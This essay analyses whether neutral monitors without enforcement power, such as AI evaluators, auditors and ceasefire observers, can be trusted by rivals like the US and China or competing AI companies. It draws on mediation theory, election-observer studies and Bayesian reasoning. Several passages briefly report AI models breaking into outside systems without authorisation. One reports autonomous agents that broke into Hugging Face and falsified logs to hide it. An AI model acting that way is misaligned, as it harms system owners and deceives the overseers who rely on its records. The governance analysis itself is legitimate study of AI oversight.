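# Neutral evaluators without enforcement power: can rivals trust them to test frontier AI?

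## What is a monitor without power to compel, and who wants one for frontier AI?

A non-coercive monitor is a third party that observes or tests what others do and reports on it, without the power to force access, punish violations or impose remedies. Many ceasefire observers work on these terms. So do the outside organisations that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, because developers can refuse them access. The arrangement is hardest to run between rivals, meaning states or companies that compete and have reason to suspect each other of cheating. Each wants to know what the other is doing but would rather reveal little about itself.

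The rivalry in AI centres on frontier systems, meaning AI models and their surrounding software that are at or near the highest capability of their time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, warned in *Verification of Frontier AI* that competition over these systems could become an arms race. The board thought that trusted and confidential ways of checking developers' claims could ease the tension. It also noted briefly that a third party whom all sides trust to do the checking may be hard to find.

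### Monitoring, verification, evaluation, enforcement

Suppose two villages fish the same lake. They agree that each will take at most fifty fish a day, using nets with mesh wide enough for young fish to escape, and they ask a schoolteacher from a third village to keep watch. When she sits on the jetty and records each boat's catch, she is monitoring. When one village claims that all its nets have the agreed mesh and she measures them with her own ruler, she is verifying, which means checking a claim without relying on the claimant's word. When she drags a net through a stocked pond to see what sizes of fish it holds, she is evaluating, which means running a structured test of what something can do. She can't learn from the pond test what anyone has caught in the lake. Enforcement requires the power to fine a village or impound its boats, which she doesn't have, and either village can send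 her home.

(The UN panel uses "verification" more loosely, for one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. That would cover the schoolteacher's whole job.)

A monitor without power to compel, like the schoolteacher, falls between a village's own logbook and a fisheries inspector. The logbook costs nothing to keep but persuades few suspicious neighbours. The inspector can board any boat and has a court to back the fine. The schoolteacher is more credible than the logbook because she belongs to neither village, but if she finds a boathouse locked, she can only record that it was locked.

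Impartiality and independence are easy to confuse. A monitor is impartial if she does not care which village comes out ahead. She is independent if neither village controls her through pay, appointment, access or a right to edit her reports. A fair-minded monitor on one village's payroll is impartial but not independent, and the other village cannot observe her motives to confirm that she is impartial.

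### Correct, believed, accepted

Now she reports that the northern village took seventy fish on Tuesday. Whether the finding is correct, whether the rival privately believes it, and whether the rival publicly accepts it are three separate questions. The credibility that matters between rivals is how much a report changes what a sceptical party privately believes. Acceptance is a party's public agreement to treat a finding as settled.

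Whether a report is accurate, whether people believe it and whether they publicly accept it are separate questions. Her count may be perfect, and the southerners may still doubt it because her cousin married a northerner. The northern elders may know she is right, because they ate the fish, and denounce her anyway. Or the southern village may accept a clean report for the sake of peace and secretly post a lookout on the hill. A mistaken report can even calm a quarrel if everyone believes it.

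People who ask whether rivals would "trust" a monitor often confuse whether its findings are correct with whether the parties believe them or accept them, and then propose the wrong fix. Better instruments make a finding more likely to be correct, but may not persuade a party who thinks the monitor has been bought. A signed promise to abide by the findings secures acceptance, at least until the first finding that hurts a signatory, but it doesn't change what the parties privately believe.

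### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation usually involves giving a system questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure ability, in hacking or biology for example. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and others examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

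To test a model's hacking ability, an evaluator might set up a hundred practice computers, each with a weakness. Each computer is a task, and the number the model breaks into is its score. A score means little until someone sets a threshold, for instance that a model that breaks into forty or more will get extra safeguards before release. The evaluator also needs access to the model, which can mean the same chat window that customers use, a version with its refusals switched off, or a desk inside the company. The type of access limits what the evaluator can conclude. If the public version refuses to hack anything, the evaluator learns that the refusals held but very little about what the model could do without them.

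The developer decides how much access evaluators get and for how long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of pre-release access to the company's Astra model and narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four days. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. NPR found no law in force that requires companies to admit outside testers, and evaluators told its reporters about short deadlines and conflicts of interest. The companies "have all the bargaining power", according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project.

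### The United States and China

When Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in late September 2026, the U.S. and China made two agreements on AI. They set up a regular "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed both agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

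The US and China agreed to an incident channel without defining an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

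The agreement would set up a communication line between the two governments. Each would learn only what the other chose to report, and the agreement gives no third party a role in checking it. The line would also work only while both governments wanted it to. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two countries agreed to revive it in November 2023, but little traffic followed.

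Expectations rose a little before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters. Shared test methods would have been a step towards a monitor, since two sides that cannot agree on how to test a system will not agree on anyone's results. The incident mechanism was still not running then.

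The meeting produced less. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but gave no details about their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described a further understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as Udinmwen (2026) also notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At present, each side has only the other's word about what happens inside its military command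 system.

So neither government has yet asked for a neutral evaluator, at least in anything these meetings produced. Proposals for one that could serve both countries come from other sources.

### The companies

The companies went further in writing on September 29, 2026, when executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported tests in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

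The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, an outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The companies will meet to set common standards, but Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing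 method. One company's auditor may therefore test things that another's ignores.

In early December the signatories each agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, so an auditor may arrive a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and the pledges remain voluntary.

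This is much better than a company evaluating itself, but the arrangement is between a company and its own board. Competitors don't see the findings in any of the four layers. If Google suspects that OpenAI is cutting corners, the accord gives it no report to read. Even with a report, Google would have to wonder whether the auditor was impartial, since OpenAI hired it.

### Why nobody is likely to hold the stick

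No authority above the United States and China can fine either of them, and Washington does not want one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, welcomed the September dialogue but rejected "a globalist scheme of control" in the same statement, Stan reported. Beijing calls for a central UN role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but that falls well short of offering to let inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

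Secrecy is a second obstacle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which even basic facts, such as where a developer's computers are or how many it has, can reveal strategically sensitive information. This problem would be most severe with an inspectorate that had a right of entry.

The United States is already using some coercion against China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that a new American rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule gives Beijing a reason to suspect that Washington would use the results of any inspection in its next round of restrictions.

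Between companies the obstacle is political and softer, since governments can compel companies, but the US government has chosen not to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, and its text says only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes even the endorsement of outside auditors as a change of course. Foreign rivals are evidently not alone in suspecting a monitor's leanings, as US officials had been wary of the best-qualified testing groups because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

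### What a report can do by itself

A monitor that can only issue reports can still be useful in three ways, which roughly match the UN panel's purposes for verification: detecting violations, deterring them and building confidence.

A monitor without power to compel can reassure rivals. A party that is keeping its promises has an interest in showing it, but on its own it can only offer its word. If a monitor's clean report convinces the other side, that side has less reason to race ahead out of fear.

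A monitor can also warn early and help distinguish accidents from attacks. Reuters reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Had the agents broken into a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by American software with doctored records. They would have had reason to doubt an American assurance that it was a mistake, since a guilty party would say the same. Support from an outsider who had examined the agents would have made the innocent explanation much easier to believe.

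A monitor can also make cheating riskier without imposing any penalty itself, because voters, customers, allies and legislators may act on a bad report even when the monitor cannot. Eastland notes that in a Quinnipiac poll, more than seven in ten American voters said they prefer candidates who back stricter limits on AI, so a company has something to lose if an evaluator catches it in a false safety claim. This works only if the report gets out and names the violator. Attribution, which means saying who was responsible for a violation as well as that one occurred, is the power that parties most often want to withhold from a monitor.

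These uses depend on convincing different people. Public pressure can build even if the accused party rejects the report, as long as onlookers find it credible. A warning is useful if its recipient takes it seriously enough to investigate. Reassurance is much harder, because a rival who expects to be cheated has to believe a report that nothing is wrong, even though successful cheating would produce the same report.

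## Why would a rival believe a monitor?

Even a clean report carries some information, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much.

### The arithmetic of suspicion

In the lake example, before the schoolteacher reports anything, the southern village thinks there is a 20% chance that the north is overfishing. She is honest but makes mistakes. She catches 80% of violations, and when the north has kept its word, she miscounts and reports a violation 10% of the time.

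In 1,000 such seasons, the north cheats in 200, and the monitor reports 160 of those violations. The north behaves in the other 800, and she raises a false alarm in 80. Since 160 of her 240 violation reports are right, a violation report should raise the south's belief that the north cheated from 20% to 67%. She reports "clean" in the remaining 760 seasons, but the north cheated in 40 of them, so a clean report should lower that belief to 5%.

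Now suppose the south thinks there is a 30% chance that the north has bought the schoolteacher, so that she reports "clean" whatever she sees. Over 1,000 seasons, the bought schoolteacher covers up 60 violations and the honest one misses 28, so 88 of the 832 clean reports are wrong. A clean report now lowers the south's belief that there was a violation only to about 11%. A violation report still raises it to 67%, because a bought schoolteacher never reports one.

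Onlookers may also suspect the monitor of the opposite bias. If they think there is a 30% chance that she works for the south and always reports a violation, her accusations become much less credible, while her clean reports remain as credible as before.

| What people think of the monitor | Belief in cheating after "violation" | Belief in cheating after "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 67% | 5% |
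| 30% chance she always clears the accused | 67% | 11% |
| 30% chance she always condemns the accused | 37% | 5% |

A report that goes against the monitor's known leaning remains credible. Suspicion that someone is paying her damages only the reports that favor that party. This is a problem for a monitor whose main job is reassurance, since a rival who fears that the accused has bought her can believe every accusation she makes and still be hard to reassure.

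Better instruments can do less to reassure a rival than confidence in the monitor's honesty. If the schoolteacher learns to catch every violation but the 30% suspicion remains, a clean report lowers the south's belief that there was a violation to about 7%. If she still misses one violation in five but the south becomes sure that she is honest, a clean report lowers it to 5%.

The result also depends on the rival's initial belief, and a rival who expects to be cheated will start well above 20%. From 50%, a clean report by a certainly honest monitor lowers the rival's belief in cheating to 18%, roughly where the calmer village started. With the 30% suspicion of the monitor, the same report lowers it only to 32%.

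These figures are invented, and they assume a crude kind of corruption. A cleverer bribed monitor would occasionally report a trivial violation to look honest, and then her accusations would also be somewhat less convincing.

### Why a peacemaker makes a poor witness

In the example, the chance that somebody has bought the monitor is a given number. In practice, it depends on things like who pays her (for today's AI evaluators, usually the developer they test) and what she wants. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out what follows from her wants alone. He was writing about mediators, who carry messages and advice between the sides of a dispute, but much of his reasoning applies to anyone whose only tool is a report.

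Kydd starts from two episodes. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that the British would fight. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but they did. In June 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms. A Russian source later said the Russians had told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously.

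Haig admitted that his sympathies were with the British, so he had reason to issue his warning whether or not it was true. Russia leaned towards Serbia, so it had no such reason. More surprisingly, Kydd claims that a strictly neutral mediator would also have had reason to issue the warning whether or not it was true.

The mediator's advice is cheap talk, meaning the speaker gives up nothing by sending it, so it persuades only if the speaker's interests make honesty plausible. In Kydd's model, one side holds 60% of a prize and a challenger wants more. The holder doesn't know how much a war would hurt the challenger. If it would hurt a lot, the challenger is bluffing and will accept the status quo. If not, it will fight unless the holder offers enough. With the figures Kydd uses for his diagrams, the two cases are equally likely, and the mediator has a hint about which is true that is right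 60% of the time. She tells the holder something, the holder makes an offer, and the challenger accepts it or goes to war.

With those figures, Kydd's formulas imply that the holder offers the challenger 50% of the prize if it believes the challenger is bluffing, and 58% if it believes the challenger is ready to fight. If the mediator's hint points to a bluff, the chance of war is 20% if she reports it honestly and about 3% if she lies. If the hint points to a fight, the chance is 5% if she is honest and 30% if she lies. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore warn of a fight in both cases. The holder can work this out too, so it ignores her.

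A mediator who also wants the holder to keep a large share dislikes needless concessions, so she would tell the holder to stand firm if she thought the challenger was bluffing. The holder can therefore believe her when she tells it to give ground. But on the same figures, and if war is as bad for her as for the holder, she must care about the holder's share at least 78% as much as the holder does. If she cares more than about 1.4 times as much, her advice becomes useless again, because she would urge the holder to stand firm whatever the hint.

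Kydd's assumptions are narrow. The mediator prefers a deal to a breakdown. She already knows something the listener doesn't, and Kydd sets aside how she learned it. She has no evidence to show, no record of past advice, and no money or troops to back her words.

The evidence is also weaker than the logic. Kydd cites research by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones, and a study by Christopher Gelpi of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which mediators restrained their own allies. But Kydd admits that many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers, which can pressure an ally as well as advise it. On Kosovo, Kydd refers readers to Andrew Stigler, who argued that Russia's interests had already diverged from Milosevic's and that the threat of invasion was not important.

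One of Kydd's side remarks may matter as much as the theorem. Haig could judge well whether the British would fight because he had long dealt with British officials, but those dealings also made him sympathetic to the British. People who know a party well enough to be worth listening to have often come to share its views.

Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, studied how a mediator can get two sides to trust each other enough to cooperate, a task closer to a monitor's. In a single encounter, a mediator with no intrinsic commitment to honesty can do this only if she cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it, and wouldn't lose too much from conflict. A mediator who wants only cooperation fails again, and this time so does one who favours a side. But a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited bias or a lack of interest in the issue.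 This is a reason to prefer a standing monitor, who will report many times, to an expert whom the parties bring in once.

A monitor of AI development who only wants to prevent an arms race has a reason to report "clean", since an accusation might start one. She belongs in the same row of the Bayes table as the bribed schoolteacher, although nobody has paid her. An evaluator that the US and China founded to calm their rivalry would have this problem from the start.

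If US officials are right that testing groups with ties to effective altruism lean towards slowing AI, they have reason to discount those groups' warnings. But they should find a clean report from the same groups unusually persuasive.

### A go-between with nothing of its own to tell

Kydd's mediator has information of her own. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, argue that a mediator who knows only what the two sides tell her adds nothing.

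In their example, Country 1 makes Country 2 a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A war would do Country 2 damage worth either 0.1 or 0.5 of the prize, with equal odds, and only Country 2 knows which. Country 1 can make a generous offer that Country 2 will accept in either case, or a stingy one that it will accept only if the damage would be 0.5. Country 1 does better on average with the stingy offer, so it makes that one, and war follows half the time.

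Adding a mediator leaves the chance of war at 50%. If she passes on what she hears, a Country 2 that dreads war will tell her that it doesn't, because the generous offer is worth 0.4 more of the prize to it. If she can't pass it on in a way that Country 1 believes, Country 2 has no reason to lie to her, but Country 1 learns nothing.

Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a large class of disputes, a mediator without information of her own can't help two sides reach any outcome they couldn't reach by talking directly. In these disputes, either side can always choose war over a settlement, and the hidden facts are things like resolve or the cost of fighting. The result holds whatever the mediator's biases or the rules of the meetings, because if one side would believe her, the other will lie to her.

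To test this, Fey and Ramsay went back to records of 688 disputes from 1937 to 1985. An earlier researcher, William Dixon, had found in the same records that mediation promoted peaceful settlement. They separated the mediators who only carried information from the other kinds of help that Dixon had counted. Carrying information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, and the other kinds did help. (A lack of significant effect is weaker than proof of no effect, but the contrast is what the theorem predicts.)

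Burcu Savun scored mediators by their embassies, trade and alliances with the disputants, as a stand-in for how much the mediators would know. Mediators with no such links had a predicted 1.4% chance of success, against 39.7% for those with the most. These links also give a mediator leverage, so knowledge can't explain the whole gap.

Fey and Ramsay think a mediator needs information that did not come from the two sides. Robert Gates had such information during the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, when he brought both governments US intelligence and the results of war games. These gave them convincing evidence that neither would gain from fighting.

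Fey and Ramsay say their result still allows an institution to help by monitoring behaviour that a rival couldn't otherwise see. The result applies when states report on their own compliance and nobody can verify the reports, which is how the AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing would work. A neutral secretariat might make a difference if it could examine a runaway agent's logs itself, but it should make none if it only relayed the channel's messages.

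### Keeping secrets and walking out

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their mediator also knows only what the two sides tell her, and she can't enforce anything. Yet with the best strategy she prevents as many wars as an arbitrator whose rulings are binding. To do this, she must meet each side privately, keep what she hears confidential, and be able to commit in advance to walking out in certain cases, even though war will follow.

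The easiest version of the scheme to follow comes from an experiment in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020). Two players must divide 100 points. Each is strong or weak, with equal odds, and knows only its own type. If they fight, only 70 points remain. Two players of the same type get 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one gets all 70. Each player privately tells the mediator "strong" or "weak", truthfully or not, and the mediator follows rules that both players know.

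- If both say "weak", she recommends 50 each.
- If one says "strong" and the other "weak", she recommends 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one five times in eight, and 50 each otherwise.
- If both say "strong", she recommends 50 each half the time. The other half she walks out, and they fight.

A weak player may be tempted to bluff by pretending to be strong. Bluffing sometimes brings 70 points from another weak player, but it risks a walkout against a strong one, which leaves the bluffer with nothing. If everyone else is honest and accepts the recommendations, the weak player can expect 43.75 points whether it bluffs or tells the truth, so it has no reason to bluff. Without the walkouts, bluffing would raise its expected score to 56.25.

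Strong players follow the mediator's recommendations because the mediator keeps their opponent's strength secret. When the mediator recommends 50 to a strong player, the chance that the opponent is also strong is four in seven, and the chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven. Fighting would therefore bring 50 points on average, no better than accepting. If the player knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight for the 70. If everyone is honest, this scheme produces peace 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the best scheme whose recommendations reveal the opponent's strength.

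Both theorems are correct, and Hörner and colleagues trace the difference to what the two sides are hiding. In Fey and Ramsay's disputes, each side hides how much a war would hurt it. A rival that learns this knows how much it can demand, but its own payoff from war doesn't change. In *Mediation and Peace*, each side hides its strength, which determines who would win. A strong player's willingness to fight then depends on how strong it thinks its rival is, so a mediator can prevent it from fighting by keeping it uncertain.

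The commitment to walk out is the least reliable part. A mediator who badly wants peace will be tempted to try one more proposal, and if the weak side expects that, it can bluff safely. Hörner and colleagues concede that without this commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Casella and colleagues think that professional mediators with long-term reputations to protect could keep it.

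They tested the theory on 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, who played for money. Each played 20 rounds of direct talks and 20 with a computer as mediator. In other rounds, another participant mediated without fixed rules. A player had a one-half chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one-third chance in the other half.

| | Direct talks | Computer mediator | Human mediator | Theory's best case |
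|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admit it (half strong) | 31% | 57% | 38% | 100% |
| Peace (half strong) | 57% | 55% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Weak players who admit it (a third strong) | 30% | 64% | 49% | 100% |
| Peace (a third strong) | 49% | 46% | 40% | 78% |

Confidentiality made people much more candid but not more peaceful. Casella and colleagues found that, in the half-strong sessions, strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the 50-point recommendations. By the sums above, accepting and fighting are worth the same to a strong player when everybody is honest, so if a few of the players who claim to be strong are really weak, fighting becomes the better choice. Each player lost very little by departing from the theory, but together these departures caused a lot of wars.

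In the sessions with fewer strong players, the best scheme didn't rely on hiding the opponent's strength. Peace still fell far short, partly because weak players kept bluffing and the computer kept withdrawing.

The students had no reason to distrust the mediator, a computer whose rules stayed on a screen in front of everyone. But they distrusted each other, and an honest and transparent third party did not change that. Mediation did a little better in the only other laboratory test of a mediation scheme that Casella and colleagues knew of, by Andreas Blume and co-authors, where only one side had a secret. It made people more truthful and raised their payoffs moderately.

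### What voters make of election observers

Election observers are a better guide than students dividing 100 points to whether a public will believe an official report. They are fully non-coercive monitors, since they attend at a government's invitation, collect and publish their own evidence, and can't annul a vote.

Bush and Prather (2018), in *Who's There?*, surveyed 1,107 Tunisians just after the presidential run-off of December 2014. Interviewers told randomly chosen respondents that observers from one of five sources had monitored the vote: the United States, the European Union, the Arab League, the African Union or Tunisia. A control group heard nothing about observers. All respondents then said whether they trusted the result and whether it reflected the will of the people.

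On average, hearing about observers did not change confidence. Only hearing about Arab League observers raised it, even though foreign critics have faulted the League's missions for having no standard method. The evidence for this effect is not firm, since a gap that large over the control group would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the Arab League had no effect.

Respondents' ratings of the observers suggest why the others failed. Tunisians thought the African Union's observers were less biased than the American ones but no more capable, and the EU's were more capable but not clearly less biased. Only the Arab League's did better on both counts. Bush and Prather suggest that people thought the Arab League understood the country because of a shared language and history, and didn't see it as favouring one side because its member states backed different sides in the region's politics.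 The study did not randomise these opinions, so this explanation is less certain than the result itself.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers read Tunisians either favourable or unfavourable findings from real observer reports on the October 2014 parliamentary election (Bush and Prather 2017, *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility*). The two groups' confidence differed by 0.1 points on a four-point scale, and neither group differed significantly from people who heard no findings. Having voted for the winning party was associated with about 0.5 points more confidence.

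Although the average effect was small, unfavourable reports considerably reduced confidence among voters for Ennahda, the main losing party. Favourable reports had no effect on them, and neither kind affected voters for the winning party. Bush and Prather offer two explanations, and the data fit both. Ennahda voters may have thought the election fair without being sure of it, so unfavourable reports could lower their confidence while favourable ones only repeated what they already thought. Or they may have believed what suited them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

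This is discouraging for rivals either way. The people with the most reason for suspicion responded to the accusation but not to the reassurance. Some of that difference can arise without prejudice. In the lake example, a violation report shifts a perfectly rational village's belief by 47 points, while a clean report shifts it by 15.

When observers accuse leaders of misconduct, the leaders attack the observers' credibility, question their motives and quote friendlier missions, according to *Blaming the Refs*, a draft paper on election monitoring. These attacks can weaken an accusation without disputing any facts. If onlookers come to believe there is a 30% chance that the observers would have condemned the leader regardless of the evidence, they should put the probability that the accusation is true at 37% instead of 67%.

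### From mediators to monitors

Fey and Ramsay's result does not apply to someone who tests an AI model herself, so long as her evidence is her own. An evaluator who runs attacks on a model learns something the developer didn't tell her, but an auditor who summarises the developer's description of its safeguards is only a messenger. Most real assessments will mix the two, so a rival would be sensible to weigh each finding by its source.

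Kydd's reasoning about motives applies wherever the audience has to take the monitor's word, so it matters much more for clean reports than for accusations. If the schoolteacher can produce the seventy fish, her loyalties don't matter, but she has nothing to produce when no fish were caught. Similarly, an evaluator who gets a model to break into a computer can show the break-in to a sceptic, who may be able to repeat it. If she tries for a week and fails, she can show her notes, but the sceptic still has to believe that she tried hard.

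The equivalence with binding arbitration in *Mediation and Peace* should not be applied to monitors. It concerns how to divide a prize and depends on each side remaining partly uninformed about the other, whereas a monitor's purpose is to tell a rival something true about the other side. The finding about candour does carry over. People admitted weakness to a confidential mediator about twice as often as to an opponent, and a developer may likewise show an evaluator a flaw that it would never show a competitor. But the evaluator must then keep part of what she knows confidential, and the competitor will wonder about that part.

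A monitor who can't force her way in can also warn beforehand that she will walk out, and publicly say that she has, if the other side withholds what she needs. The threat works only if her leaving would hurt the inspected party. In the laboratory a walkout meant a fight, but a company that can quickly hire another evaluator has much less to fear.

The Tunisian findings apply here with fewer adjustments, since election observers do collect their own evidence. But most Tunisians had heard little about the observers. An intelligence service judging a report on a foreign laboratory would have its own sources and much firmer expectations, so one report would probably change its view less.

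Kydd's argument about friendly advisers raises a harder problem. Washington would find a clean report on a Chinese laboratory most convincing if the evaluators were known to be suspicious of China, and Beijing would likewise put most trust in a clean report on an American laboratory from evaluators suspicious of the United States. But each government decides which evaluators to let in, and has good reason to choose ones friendlier to itself, whose clean reports the other government will discount.

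## What have ceasefire monitors without power achieved?

Ceasefire monitors have worked without enforcement power since the late 1940s, when the United Nations sent its first observers to the Middle East and South Asia. About a third of the 2,107 ceasefires reached worldwide between 1989 and 2018 provided for monitoring (Verjee, 2025, *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*), though the monitors did not always arrive.

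### Does peace last longer where observers go?

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, compared 115 spells of peace during or after civil wars. A spell begins when the fighting stops and ends if the same parties go back to war. That happened 47 times before her data end in December 1999. International missions followed 41 of the wars. Eight were observer missions, which are usually small and unarmed. The rest had lightly armed troops, large civilian staffs who ran things like elections, or a mandate to impose peace by force.

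War resumed in 42% of the cases without a mission and 39% of those with one, but this small difference may understate the missions' effect because peacekeepers don't go to countries at random. Peace tends to last after one side wins outright, and peacekeepers went to only 11% of those cases, against more than 78% of the wars that stopped in an informal truce. Fortna compares this to medicine, where sicker patients get more treatment, so a drug can look useless if nobody accounts for how ill the patients were.

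She therefore estimated the risk that war would resume at any given time, allowing for factors including how the war had ended, its length and death toll, and the country's level of development and army size. With observers present, the risk was 80% lower. With an enforcement mission, it was 88% higher, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

This is the most favorable statistical evidence for monitors without power, but it rests on eight missions, and war returned in two of those cases. Fortna's standard error is compatible with a reduction of about 30% to about 94%. The estimate for the years after 1989 alone is almost the same (81%) but too imprecise on its own to rule out no effect.

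Fortna also could not measure how much the parties wanted peace. Observers need an invitation, and a government planning an offensive has little reason to send one. Her partial answer is that consent-based missions were less likely after a formal treaty than after a truce, so they weren't simply going where the parties had promised the most. But a signed treaty is a rough measure of good intentions.

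She also found that countries with large armies rarely admit peacekeepers, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to put a monitor between Washington and Beijing. Nigeria, Mexico, India and the Philippines all sent troops to missions abroad but resisted having missions at home.

Later work has reached similar findings. *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, by Clayton and Sticher, examines the written civil-war ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 and uses deaths in the fighting to judge how long each one held. Agreements with compliance mechanisms, such as monitoring, held longer than those that only promised to stop the shooting. Agreements that also dealt with demobilisation and the underlying dispute held longest. Scholars from the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame project that tracks how parties carry out peace agreements, wrote in Asia Times that safeguards such as third-party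 monitoring can raise success rates by more than 29%, where success means no return to fighting within five years. Both findings share the earlier work's difficulty, because the parties chose their own safeguards, and those who mean to keep a promise are more willing to be watched.

### Three services, and a side effect

According to Clayton and Sticher, monitors help a ceasefire by identifying who violated it and telling accidents from deliberate attacks. Monitors also warn early of preparations that don't yet break the truce, such as troops moving up to the line, so that neither side can use the lull to gain a military advantage.

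Verjee, who advised the mediators in South Sudan's civil war before its government expelled him, thinks this account is too favorable. He interviewed nearly 100 former monitors and studied archives on missions in four countries. He argues that monitors also give the parties an audience. A commander may open fire to send a message he knows the monitors will pass on, to test what they can detect, or to see whether anyone abroad will react to their report. Monitoring may therefore cause some violations, though Verjee doesn't estimate how many.

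### Aceh, 2005–06

Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had been fighting over the province of Aceh since 1976. They signed a peace agreement in Helsinki on 15 August 2005, eight months after the Indian Ocean tsunami devastated the province. GAM gave up its demand for independence, and Indonesia offered self-government. Both sides agreed to let the European Union and five Southeast Asian countries monitor the deal with just over 200 unarmed staff.

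The Helsinki agreement promised the monitors freedom of movement and gave neither party a veto over their operations. It also made the mission head's rulings on disputes binding, an authority most monitors lack, but he had no means of enforcing them.

Much of the monitors' work was counting. GAM had agreed to hand over 840 weapons and disband 3,000 fighters, and Indonesia had agreed to cut its forces in Aceh to 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police. In each of four rounds between September and the end of the year, GAM handed in some of its weapons, the monitors inspected them and cut them up, and Indonesia withdrew some of its troops. GAM handed in 1,018 weapons altogether, of which the monitors accepted 840 and rejected 178. Indonesia disputed 71 of the accepted weapons but completed its withdrawal anyway.

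The Indonesian government accepted the count without fully believing it, publicly treating it as settled while telling the monitors that it thought some of the guns shouldn't have qualified. It could do so because the four rounds were small, so neither side risked much at any one time. If the rebels had cheated in October, the troops due to leave in November would still have been there.

The mission left on 15 December 2006, four days after Aceh elected a former GAM member as governor. Some of what the agreement had promised was still unfinished, including a human rights court and a truth commission.

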